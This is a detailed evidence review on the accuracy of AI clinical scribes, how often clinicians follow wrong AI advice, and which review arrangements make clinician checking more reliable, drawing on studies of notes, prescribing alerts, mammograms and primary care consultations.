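Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3% of 565 notes. The share ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products, but the researchers warn against ranking them because one received transcripts and the other two received recordings. The share was 43.4% for notes of British primary care consultations, in which real clinicians saw actors. None of the products had access to a patient record, which could have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding those two kinds of error lowers the overall share to 24.8%.

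AI models counted the errors. One model proposed possible errors, two models then tried to refute them, and a third settled disagreements. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The lead author's address is at a company, Composo, but according to the paper, it evaluates none of its authors' products.

The share of notes flagged depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of 115 notes, the standard method flagged 27.8%. When the researchers told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor, it flagged 96.5%.

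*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in Californian clinics in July and August 2024. Doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes from visits with real patients and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. They found that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could cause serious harm. They probably missed some omissions because they relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

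Draper and colleagues tested seven scribes on eight simulated British consultations between August 2024 and January 2025. They compared each summary with a full transcript, and four doctors rated the errors.

| Study | Age of the products | Invented content | Omissions | Clinically important errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | June to August 2026 | 29.3% of verified findings were additions | 23.1% of verified findings; 15.4% of notes | 77% of graded findings, after filtering out minor ones |
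| Taylor and colleagues | July to August 2024 | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | 5.3% of notes |
| Draper and colleagues | August 2024 to January 2025 | 7.8% of errors | 83.8% of errors | 18.8% of invented items; 5.3% of omissions |

Much of the wide gap between the omission figures comes from how the researchers counted. The models in the Fox study rejected a reported omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note or wasn't clearly important. As a share of notes, the Fox study's figure is 15.4%, close to Taylor's 18%.

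In the two older studies, invented content was less common than omissions but more likely to be serious. In Taylor's pilot, doctors gave a serious rating to 9 of the 41 notes with invented content and 7 of the 64 with omissions. Omissions were common enough in Draper's study to make up 60% of the serious errors, and a GP who checked only for invented content would miss them.

Other tests also found errors in every product. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six scribes for primary care, found omissions in all six. A 2025 study of five scribes, described by The Hospitalist, found an average of three potentially moderate-to-severe errors per case. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, a preprint from October 2025, found that simulated patients' accents made no significant difference to the total number of errors,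 though one type of speech impairment substantially reduced accuracy. To judge whether the accent finding applies to its own patients, an Australian practice would need to know how their accents compare with those tested.

GPs' own notes are not perfect either. In the Australian study, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), two GPs conducted four simulated consultations while four AI scribes listened. Three other GPs, who didn't know who or what had written each note, gave the scribes' notes average scores of 40 to 45 out of 50 and the GPs' notes 38. With so few cases, the overall difference was not statistically significant. The ethics approval dates from 2024, so the scribes were probably much older than those in the Fox study.

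A larger American study found the opposite. UW Medicine reported that Veterans Health Administration researchers compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on five recorded primary care visits, and that the human notes scored higher in every case. The American clinicians worked from recordings, while the Australian GPs had to type while running a consultation. That could explain much of the disagreement, and the Australian set-up is closer to a GP's working day.

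The raters in Foo's study also marked GPs down for writing things they hadn't said. One GP told the patient "let's get some blood tests done" and then listed the specific tests in the note. A scribe could not have known which tests she meant. GPs who use a scribe have to say such details aloud or add them during the check.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

False statements are easier for a GP to catch than omissions. When she reads "MRI arranged", she only has to decide whether that happened. To notice that the draft omits ibuprofen, she has to recall the consultation without a prompt and compare everything she remembers with the draft. She will miss the omission if she has forgotten that ibuprofen was mentioned.

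AI reviewers also have difficulty finding omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI models pairs of notes, one sound and one with a planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with an omission. A practice shouldn't assume that a second AI tool will find what its scribe left out.

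The evidence about human reviewers is less clear. The same paper cites an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other planted errors. The argument that omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to rely on memory is still persuasive for a GP at the end of a long day, but the experiment did not find a clear difference.

Many omissions are also harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports omissions in six of 50 AI drafts. Six doctors had also written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. A short note is supposed to leave things out, so the GP needs to find the few omissions that would change what the next doctor does, such as a missing drug, allergy, warning sign or follow-up plan.

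### How many errors get past the check

If a GP signs 30 AI-drafted notes a day, one note in 20 contains an important error, and she catches 80% of those errors, she would still sign about three notes with an important error every ten working days. All three inputs are assumptions.

- 30 notes × 1/20 = 1.5 important errors a day
- 1.5 errors × 20% missed = 0.3 errors a day in the saved record
- 0.3 errors × 5 days = 1.5 errors a week

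Over a 46-week working year, that comes to 69. For the GP described earlier, who has 17 drafts a day, the weekly figure would be 0.85. Most of these errors will never hurt anyone, because a later doctor will ask again or the detail won't matter. But each stays in the record, where another clinician or software may rely on it.

The one-in-20 assumption is close to the 5.3% in Taylor's pilot. The 80% assumption is harder to defend. In the emergency department study, five of six doctors removed an invented procedure from a draft, but that was only one error. In the planted-error experiment, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

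| Assumed share of notes with an important error | Assumed share caught | Errors missed per day | Errors missed per five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 30% | 1.05 | About 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 80% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 in 5 | 30% | 4.2 | 21 |

The scribe's accuracy and the GP's checking matter about equally here. Switching from a scribe that makes important errors in one note in five to one that makes them in one in 20 cuts the number GPs miss by three-quarters, provided they read the notes as carefully as before.

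### What the check does to the time saved

A scribe saves time only if checking and correcting the draft takes less time than writing the note. A GP who could type a note in five minutes, but spends four and a half minutes checking and correcting the scribe's draft, saves 30 seconds.

AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time in ordinary use. Howden describes a large American study, published in April 2026, in which clinicians with scribes spent 16 minutes less per day on documentation, a fall of 10%. Primary care clinicians saved nearly 27 minutes. The study found no significant reduction in documentation outside working hours, and the researchers noted that some of the time saved on writing might go into reviewing and editing. Scott and colleagues reviewed earlier work that reported reductions in documentation time of up to 25%. Randomised trials are rarer and don't always audit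 the notes. Fox and colleagues mention a trial of two products, covering 48,349 visits with a scribe, that relied on a survey to learn about errors.

A saving of 27 minutes over 30 notes is 54 seconds per note, so a GP who has been skimming her drafts would lose all of it if she spent an extra minute on each one. Some doctors clearly read or rewrite much more than others. In Taylor's pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited, but they may still have read them, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they formally assessed. In the British survey, though, 41% of GPs said they corrected nearly all of their drafts.

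The same limit applies to other tools. If a GP has to read the whole guideline to verify a chatbot's answer, the chatbot has saved her only the time it takes to find the guideline. If she uses software to assess moles but still examines each one as thoroughly as before, she saves no time but gets a second opinion. An AI scribe can also be worth having even if it saves no time, because it lets her look at the patient while they talk.

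A GP can save some time by checking the drug doses in a note word by word and reading less important details, such as an account of the patient's holiday, less closely. She still needs the practice to leave time for this. An expert quoted by TechTarget warned that employers who expect scribes to make clinicians faster may add to their workload and leave less protected time for review. If a practice uses those 27 minutes to book one more patient, the GP has another note to check and no extra time to check it.

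## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong AI suggestions range from about one in six to well over half, depending on the task, the clinician's experience and how the researchers counted. A GP who prescribes the wrong drug after a wrong suggestion might have chosen that drug anyway. The useful figure is therefore how much worse GPs do with wrong advice than with no advice, but several well-known experiments lack that comparison. Nearly all of them also use invented patients, because researchers can't ethically give wrong advice to doctors treating real ones.

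### Decision support before generative AI

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on automation bias in healthcare and other fields. According to a summary on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), the review covered 74 studies and found that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

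Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, tested 26 British GPs. Each GP prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw the software's advice and could then change the prescription. The advice was right 70% of the time. The GPs' accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it, although in 5.2% of cases the GP changed a correct prescription to a wrong one.

The 5.2% is small because it is a share of all 520 cases, including those where the advice was right or the GP was already wrong. The advice was wrong in about 156 cases. If the GPs began with the right answer in half of those, as they did overall, they started with about 79 correct prescriptions and changed 27 of them, or roughly a third, to incorrect ones. By the same estimate, when the advice was right they corrected 68 of about 180 wrong prescriptions, or 38%. So these GPs were almost as likely to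 change their answers when the software was wrong as when it was right. Their average improved mainly because the software was right more often than they were.

GPs' trust in the tool, their confidence in their own answer and the difficulty of the case all affected how often they switched answers. Less experienced GPs switched more often, but did not make more automation bias errors. Goddard had also planned to test the effect of time pressure, but too few GPs took part to do so.

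Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran a larger experiment in Australia with the kind of pop-up alert that GPs know well. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients each. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts in three scenarios, flagged the dangerous medicine in another three, and missed it but flagged a safe one in the last three.

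| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission: left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students often missed dangerous prescriptions even when they had no alerts to rely on, so only 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8% can be attributed to the software's failure to warn them. False alarms had a larger effect. Students almost never left out a safe medicine on their own, but they did so nearly two-thirds of the time when an alert wrongly warned against it.

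The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them against the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. Australian guidance gives GPs much the same instruction. Most of the students still followed the false alarm, but they were inexperienced and had no real patient to worry about.

Lyell and colleagues found no clear effect from interrupting the students or from giving them longer scenarios with more medicines. This may be compatible with Goddard's finding about difficulty, because a long list of medicines takes more reading but may not make any one decision harder. The interruption was mild, a single dose calculation, so the result is weak evidence of how a GP would respond with a full waiting room and a phone ringing.

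### How much experience protects a clinician

The best-known experiment on how clinicians' experience affects their response to wrong AI advice is by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, reports the results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

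| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups performed almost identically when the software's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked its radiologists' ratings while the software was working well could not have told who depended on it. The differences appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced readers got more than half of those images wrong.

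The drop can't be used as an estimate for a breast clinic, because no AI produced the suggestions, 12 of the 40 were wrong, and nobody's treatment depended on the ratings. The figures also compare ratings made with correct and incorrect advice, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the images without advice.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found much stronger protection among advanced residents. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast cases, each with a stated AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Wrong estimates cut early-stage residents' correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% overall, and from 92% to 48% for cancers. Advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, made correct decisions 90.7% of the time with accurate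 estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

The two experiments' results probably differ because the mistakes were easier to see in the second. Residents read a description of the findings instead of interpreting an image, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones. Someone who knows which written findings suggest cancer will notice when the software rates them as low risk. The advanced residents did notice, and typically rated their confidence in a wrong estimate at 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents rated theirs at 3. With only ten residents in each group, though, the true difference could be much smaller.

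Experience therefore has to be in the task at hand. A GP with 25 years in practice may be an expert on tiredness in new parents but closer to an early-stage resident when software scores a photograph of a mole. *Confidence in AI in general practice* describes research on GPs who used AI to detect skin cancer, in which only 10% correctly disagreed with the AI when it was wrong. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many GPs would have diagnosed those lesions correctly without AI. If only 30% would have, the software misled 20% of the GPs, and the other 70% would have been wrong anyway.

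Experts can also miss problems that software fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The group was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors. Still, the study compared the same readers with and without AI, and its result matches the omission errors in the Australian prescribing experiment. A GP who sees no interaction alert may likewise check the medicines list less carefully.

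In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias could therefore be a general tendency to defer to any source that seems knowledgeable.

### Advice from language models

Chatbots explain their advice fluently, which might make errors easier to catch or more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group could consult unmodified language-model suggestions for six invented cases. The other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

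Sánchez reports that the physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the software's suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registered protocol, specifies that graders would not know which group each doctor was in, which makes biased marking an unlikely explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

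The most relevant experiment for GPs used the software's own mistakes. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, asked 13 Spanish family doctors to hold a total of 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw its suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions but did not display them.

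The hidden suggestions provide a baseline that most studies lack, which is how often doctors make the same mistake as the software without prompting. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's. The left-hand column is the total number of consultations minus those with a wrong suggestion.

| | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw the suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
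| Suggestion was hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors' decisions matched the wrong suggestion 57% of the time when it was shown and 40% of the time when it was hidden (bottom row). The 57% therefore overstates how often doctors followed wrong advice. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, so the software may have caused about eight. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8), which is consistent with either no effect or a very large one.

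The columns also show the same pattern as Goddard's results. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. These doctors were apparently no better than Goddard's GPs at judging which advice to follow.

The doctors still did better with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The gain for the first diagnosis alone was smaller and could have been due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

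There are several reasons to be careful with this result. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, as they normally could in practice. Half the doctors were 30 or younger, and the cases were unusually hard. The assistant ran on GPT-4o in spring 2025, and newer models may make fewer or different mistakes.

Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant raised accuracy most on the hardest quarter of cases, by 43.9 percentage points, and lowered it by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. This is plausible because a doctor who already knows the answer has little to gain from advice and could be led away from that answer. But part of the pattern probably comes from how the researchers defined a hard case, which was one that the unassisted doctors got wrong. If those few doctors did badly on a case by chance,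 it counted as hard, and the assisted doctors would look better on it even if the software had no effect. The researchers treat this finding, and a similar one suggesting that weaker doctors benefit most, as hypotheses to test.

### When AI advice helps

Other studies also found that AI improved decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest symptoms after a walk. The physicians answered four questions and could then revise their answers with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male actor and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor.

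This is good evidence that doctors will change their minds, but it is little evidence of how they respond to bad advice, because the researchers supplied prepared answers that favoured the correct choice for the first two questions. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose to send the patient to an emergency department, as the guidelines recommend, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers put the case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. Had the doctors received that wrong advice, it would have matched what most of them first chose and given them no reason to reconsider.

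Doctors also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to how well 50 physicians reasoned through complex written cases. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that didn't fit their first impression, but the trial did not measure why. A campaign to make doctors more suspicious of AI could lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more good advice.

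*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation that tested the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice on 223 health professionals. Correct advice raised their chance of a right decision "by a factor of ten", which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. When the advice was incorrect, participants were well below their unaided accuracy.

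The most convincing evidence of benefit comes from trials with real patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that marked possible growths raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

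In both trials, a doctor could check the software by looking again at the spot it had marked. A suggested diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helped in these trials but not in the 2024 GPT-4 trial. The idea is untested but plausible, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which people deferred to software more as its output became harder to verify.

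One large trial tested for automation bias in ordinary clinics and did not find it. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Some talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who received its report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. If the 111 specialists had been copying the reports, their notes for these patients should have differed from their notes for patients who hadn't used the chatbot. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

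This is reassuring about wholesale copying but is weaker evidence about rare mistakes. If the chatbot is usually right, a specialist who accepts everything it suggests will write much the same notes as one who works everything out alone, so the comparison would not detect five copied errors in a thousand notes. The specialists also spent an average of 15 seconds on the reports, and most of those who found the chatbot useful for decisions named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. The specialists were probably taking some account of these suggestions. A test for automation bias would have to examine what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong.

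### How often the advice has to be right

Since advice can help and harm, it is worth calculating how accurate a tool must be before a clinician is better off with it. Call her accuracy without the tool u, her accuracy when the tool is right c, and her accuracy when it is wrong w. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, her accuracy with it is:

pc + (1 − p)w

This is higher than u only when:

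p > (u − w) / (c − w)

For the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study, c was 79.7% and w was 19.8%. The figures don't include unaided accuracy, but if it was 70%, the threshold would be 50.2 divided by 59.9, or about 84%. The suggestions in the main part of the experiment were right 70% of the time, which would have given these radiologists an overall accuracy of about 62%, worse than the assumed 70% without help.

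This threshold depends heavily on the assumed unaided accuracy. If that were 60%, the tool would need to be right only 67% of the time. For the very experienced radiologists, an unaided accuracy of 70% also gives a threshold of 67%, but they would probably be more accurate than that without the tool. At 78%, their threshold rises to 88%. They resist bad advice better than their junior colleagues but gain less from good advice, so a tool that helps trainees could make specialists less accurate.

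Lyell and colleagues measured all three quantities, so there is no need to guess them. Their error rates, converted to accuracy, give very different thresholds for the two tasks.

| Task | Unaided (u) | Advice right (c) | Advice wrong (w) | Tool must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists rating a mammogram | 70% (assumed) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 84% |
| Students catching a dangerous prescription | 50.9% | 91.7% | 22.2% | 41% |
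| Students prescribing a safe medicine | 92.6% | 94.7% | 35.7% | 96% |

Students were bad at catching dangerous prescriptions, so even a mediocre alert system would help them. They were already good at prescribing safe medicines, so false alarms could do little except harm. The combined threshold is about 67% if both errors count equally. But missing a dangerous prescription should count for more, because one of them was potentially lethal, and leaving out a safe medicine for a few days is often less serious. A practice that cares mainly about severe harm could reasonably accept a tool with many false alarms, as long as its doctors keep reading the alerts.

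The formula also assumes that unaided clinicians do equally well on the cases the tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong, but results from the Spanish consultations suggest they don't. When the suggestion was hidden, doctors' first diagnosis was correct in 64% of the cases the assistant also got right, but in only about 30% of those it got wrong, as calculated from the published counts. Bad advice does less harm when the doctor would probably have misdiagnosed the case anyway. Allowing for this lowers the threshold in that study from about 56% to about 51%, though the numbers are too small for either figure to be precise. The assistant was right about 64% of the time, above both figures, which fits the doctors' modest improvement.

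A third complication is that c and w can change with p. People may reasonably trust a tool that is right 99% of the time, and check it less than one that is wrong a third of the time. Their accuracy on the 1% of cases where the tool is wrong could then be lower than in any of these experiments. The tool would still be well worth using on average, but the practice could not rely on review to catch its rare mistakes.

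Some patients can also be worse off even when prescribing improves on average. In Goddard's experiment, 68 prescriptions improved and 27 became worse. In real practice, those 27 would have been for patients whose GP had the right answer before seeing the advice.

### From invented patients to a real practice

There is real-world evidence for one older kind of software, which prints a diagnosis on heart tracings. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of tracings on which the computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, even though they had the tracing in front of them to check. That rate is much lower than the mammogram experiment would suggest, but 10% of cases still led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

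A GP in her own practice has advantages over a volunteer reading a vignette. She may have known the patient for years, and she can examine him, phone a colleague or ask him to come back another day. Unlike the volunteer, she also has to live with the consequences if she is wrong. However, being watched could make the volunteer more careful than usual. None of the experiments recreated the conditions of a GP running 40 minutes late, and the one that tried to test time pressure could not recruit enough GPs.

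The planted errors were obvious. Lyell's team chose dangerous prescriptions that were unambiguously wrong, and the breast imaging estimates were far from the truth. Real software makes some mistakes like that, and a GP will catch many of them. But it also makes mistakes in cases that confuse everybody, where the GP has no firm opinion to weigh against the advice. Experiments with obvious errors may therefore underestimate how often doctors accept a wrong suggestion and overestimate how many correct decisions it overturns.

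The high error rates also exaggerate the total harm, because a practice would soon stop using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. But participants who notice repeated mistakes may become suspicious, so they could be less likely to follow any given wrong suggestion than they would be with a better tool. There is no reliable way to convert the study results into rates for everyday practice. For reasons like these, Sánchez rates most of the evidence of harm as preliminary. Sánchez also points out that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harm.

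Interviews give some idea of how clinicians use AI outside experiments. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German GP trainees between March and June 2026. Most used AI daily or several times a week, usually through free tools on their own devices. Many formed a view first and then asked the AI to confirm or challenge it. Fourteen stressed that the decision remained theirs, but three admitted that AI answers had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Seven thought GPs were especially susceptible because they work alone. One explained that in a hospital you would call the senior doctor. Another said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge", which is a problem when people consult AI about things they don't know. The interviews can't establish how often trainees follow wrong advice, because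 trainees can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

Almost none of this research concerns AI scribes, the AI tool GPs use most. Doctors in the planted-error experiment on notes missed most of the mistakes, but overlooking an error in a long note is different from accepting a recommendation over one's own judgement. A doctor who overlooks an error may have had a lapse of attention, and would have disagreed with the line if she had seen it.

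As a rough example, suppose decision support gives a GP 20 recommendations a day and 5% are wrong, which is five wrong recommendations in a five-day week. If she accepts a quarter of them, as clinicians did with the heart tracings, she follows about one a week. At the 57% rate from the Spanish consultations, she follows nearly three, but she would have made two of those mistakes without the software, so it adds a little under one wrong decision a week. That harm has to be weighed against any improvements from the other 95 recommendations.

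## What makes clinician review more reliable?

The evidence for most of the usual remedies for automation bias is weak. Explanations and warnings had little effect in trials, and health workers who decided before seeing the AI's answer were still poor at choosing which advice to follow. A more promising arrangement is for the clinician to decide and the software to check for errors. In Kenyan clinics, reviewers who read the notes judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better under this arrangement, but a later trial found no clear benefit to patients.

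### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A GP who makes a provisional diagnosis before seeing the software's can compare the two, and has a reason to look again if they differ. If she sees the software's answer first, she may only look for evidence that supports it.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this order with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician independently examined each patient and provided all the actual care, so the model's advice never affected anyone's treatment. The physician later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

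The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted needed medicines slightly less often but included more tests of little use. Even so, the workers reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters, so a practice shouldn't judge a tool by how much its doctors like it.

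This study is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. All the health workers wrote a plan before seeing the advice, so it can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the advice first. But it suggests that deciding first does little to protect a clinician who lacks the knowledge to judge a disagreement. Goddard's GPs also prescribed before seeing the software's advice, and they still gave up roughly a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. On familiar problems, an Australian GP would probably be better than the Kano health workers at telling good advice from bad. Deciding first is still worthwhile because it takes seconds and gives her a view of her own to defend.

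### Showing explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer spot faulty reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases alone and six with an AI prediction. Three of those six predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

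Half the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's account by Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

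| | Change in accuracy without an explanation | Change in accuracy with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval also includes a recovery of more than half of the lost accuracy, so explanations may still be useful. If the estimates in the table are right, AI without explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the model behaved normally in more than about 80% of cases. With explanations, the threshold would be about 67%.

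A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not why. If a rib is highlighted, it is hard for a doctor with a patient waiting to work out that the model is using bone density as a clue to age, and that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

Later research on heatmap-style explanations is no more encouraging. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

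*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will look helpful even if it doesn't help them recognise mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

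Language models can produce written explanations, which may be easier to check than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which physicians diagnosed radiology cases either without AI advice or with advice in one of three formats: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, so the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between formats. For a GP, the most important comparison is how accurately physicians diagnose with each format when the model is wrong, because a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis could mislead them more than the diagnosis alone.

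### When the clinician decides and the software looks for errors

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reviews the record as the clinician writes it. When she finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record to a language model. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice she can ignore. She must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

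This design has two advantages over software that proposes a diagnosis. The clinician records her decision before she sees any advice on it, and the software interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. A wrong alert can still mislead her, and she may trust a green tick more than she should.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Most of the clinicians in the study were clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table covers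 the main study period, which followed a one-month introduction.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

Based on these figures, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. If Australian GPs make fewer errors, the same relative reduction would prevent fewer errors, but the tool could still produce as many false alarms.

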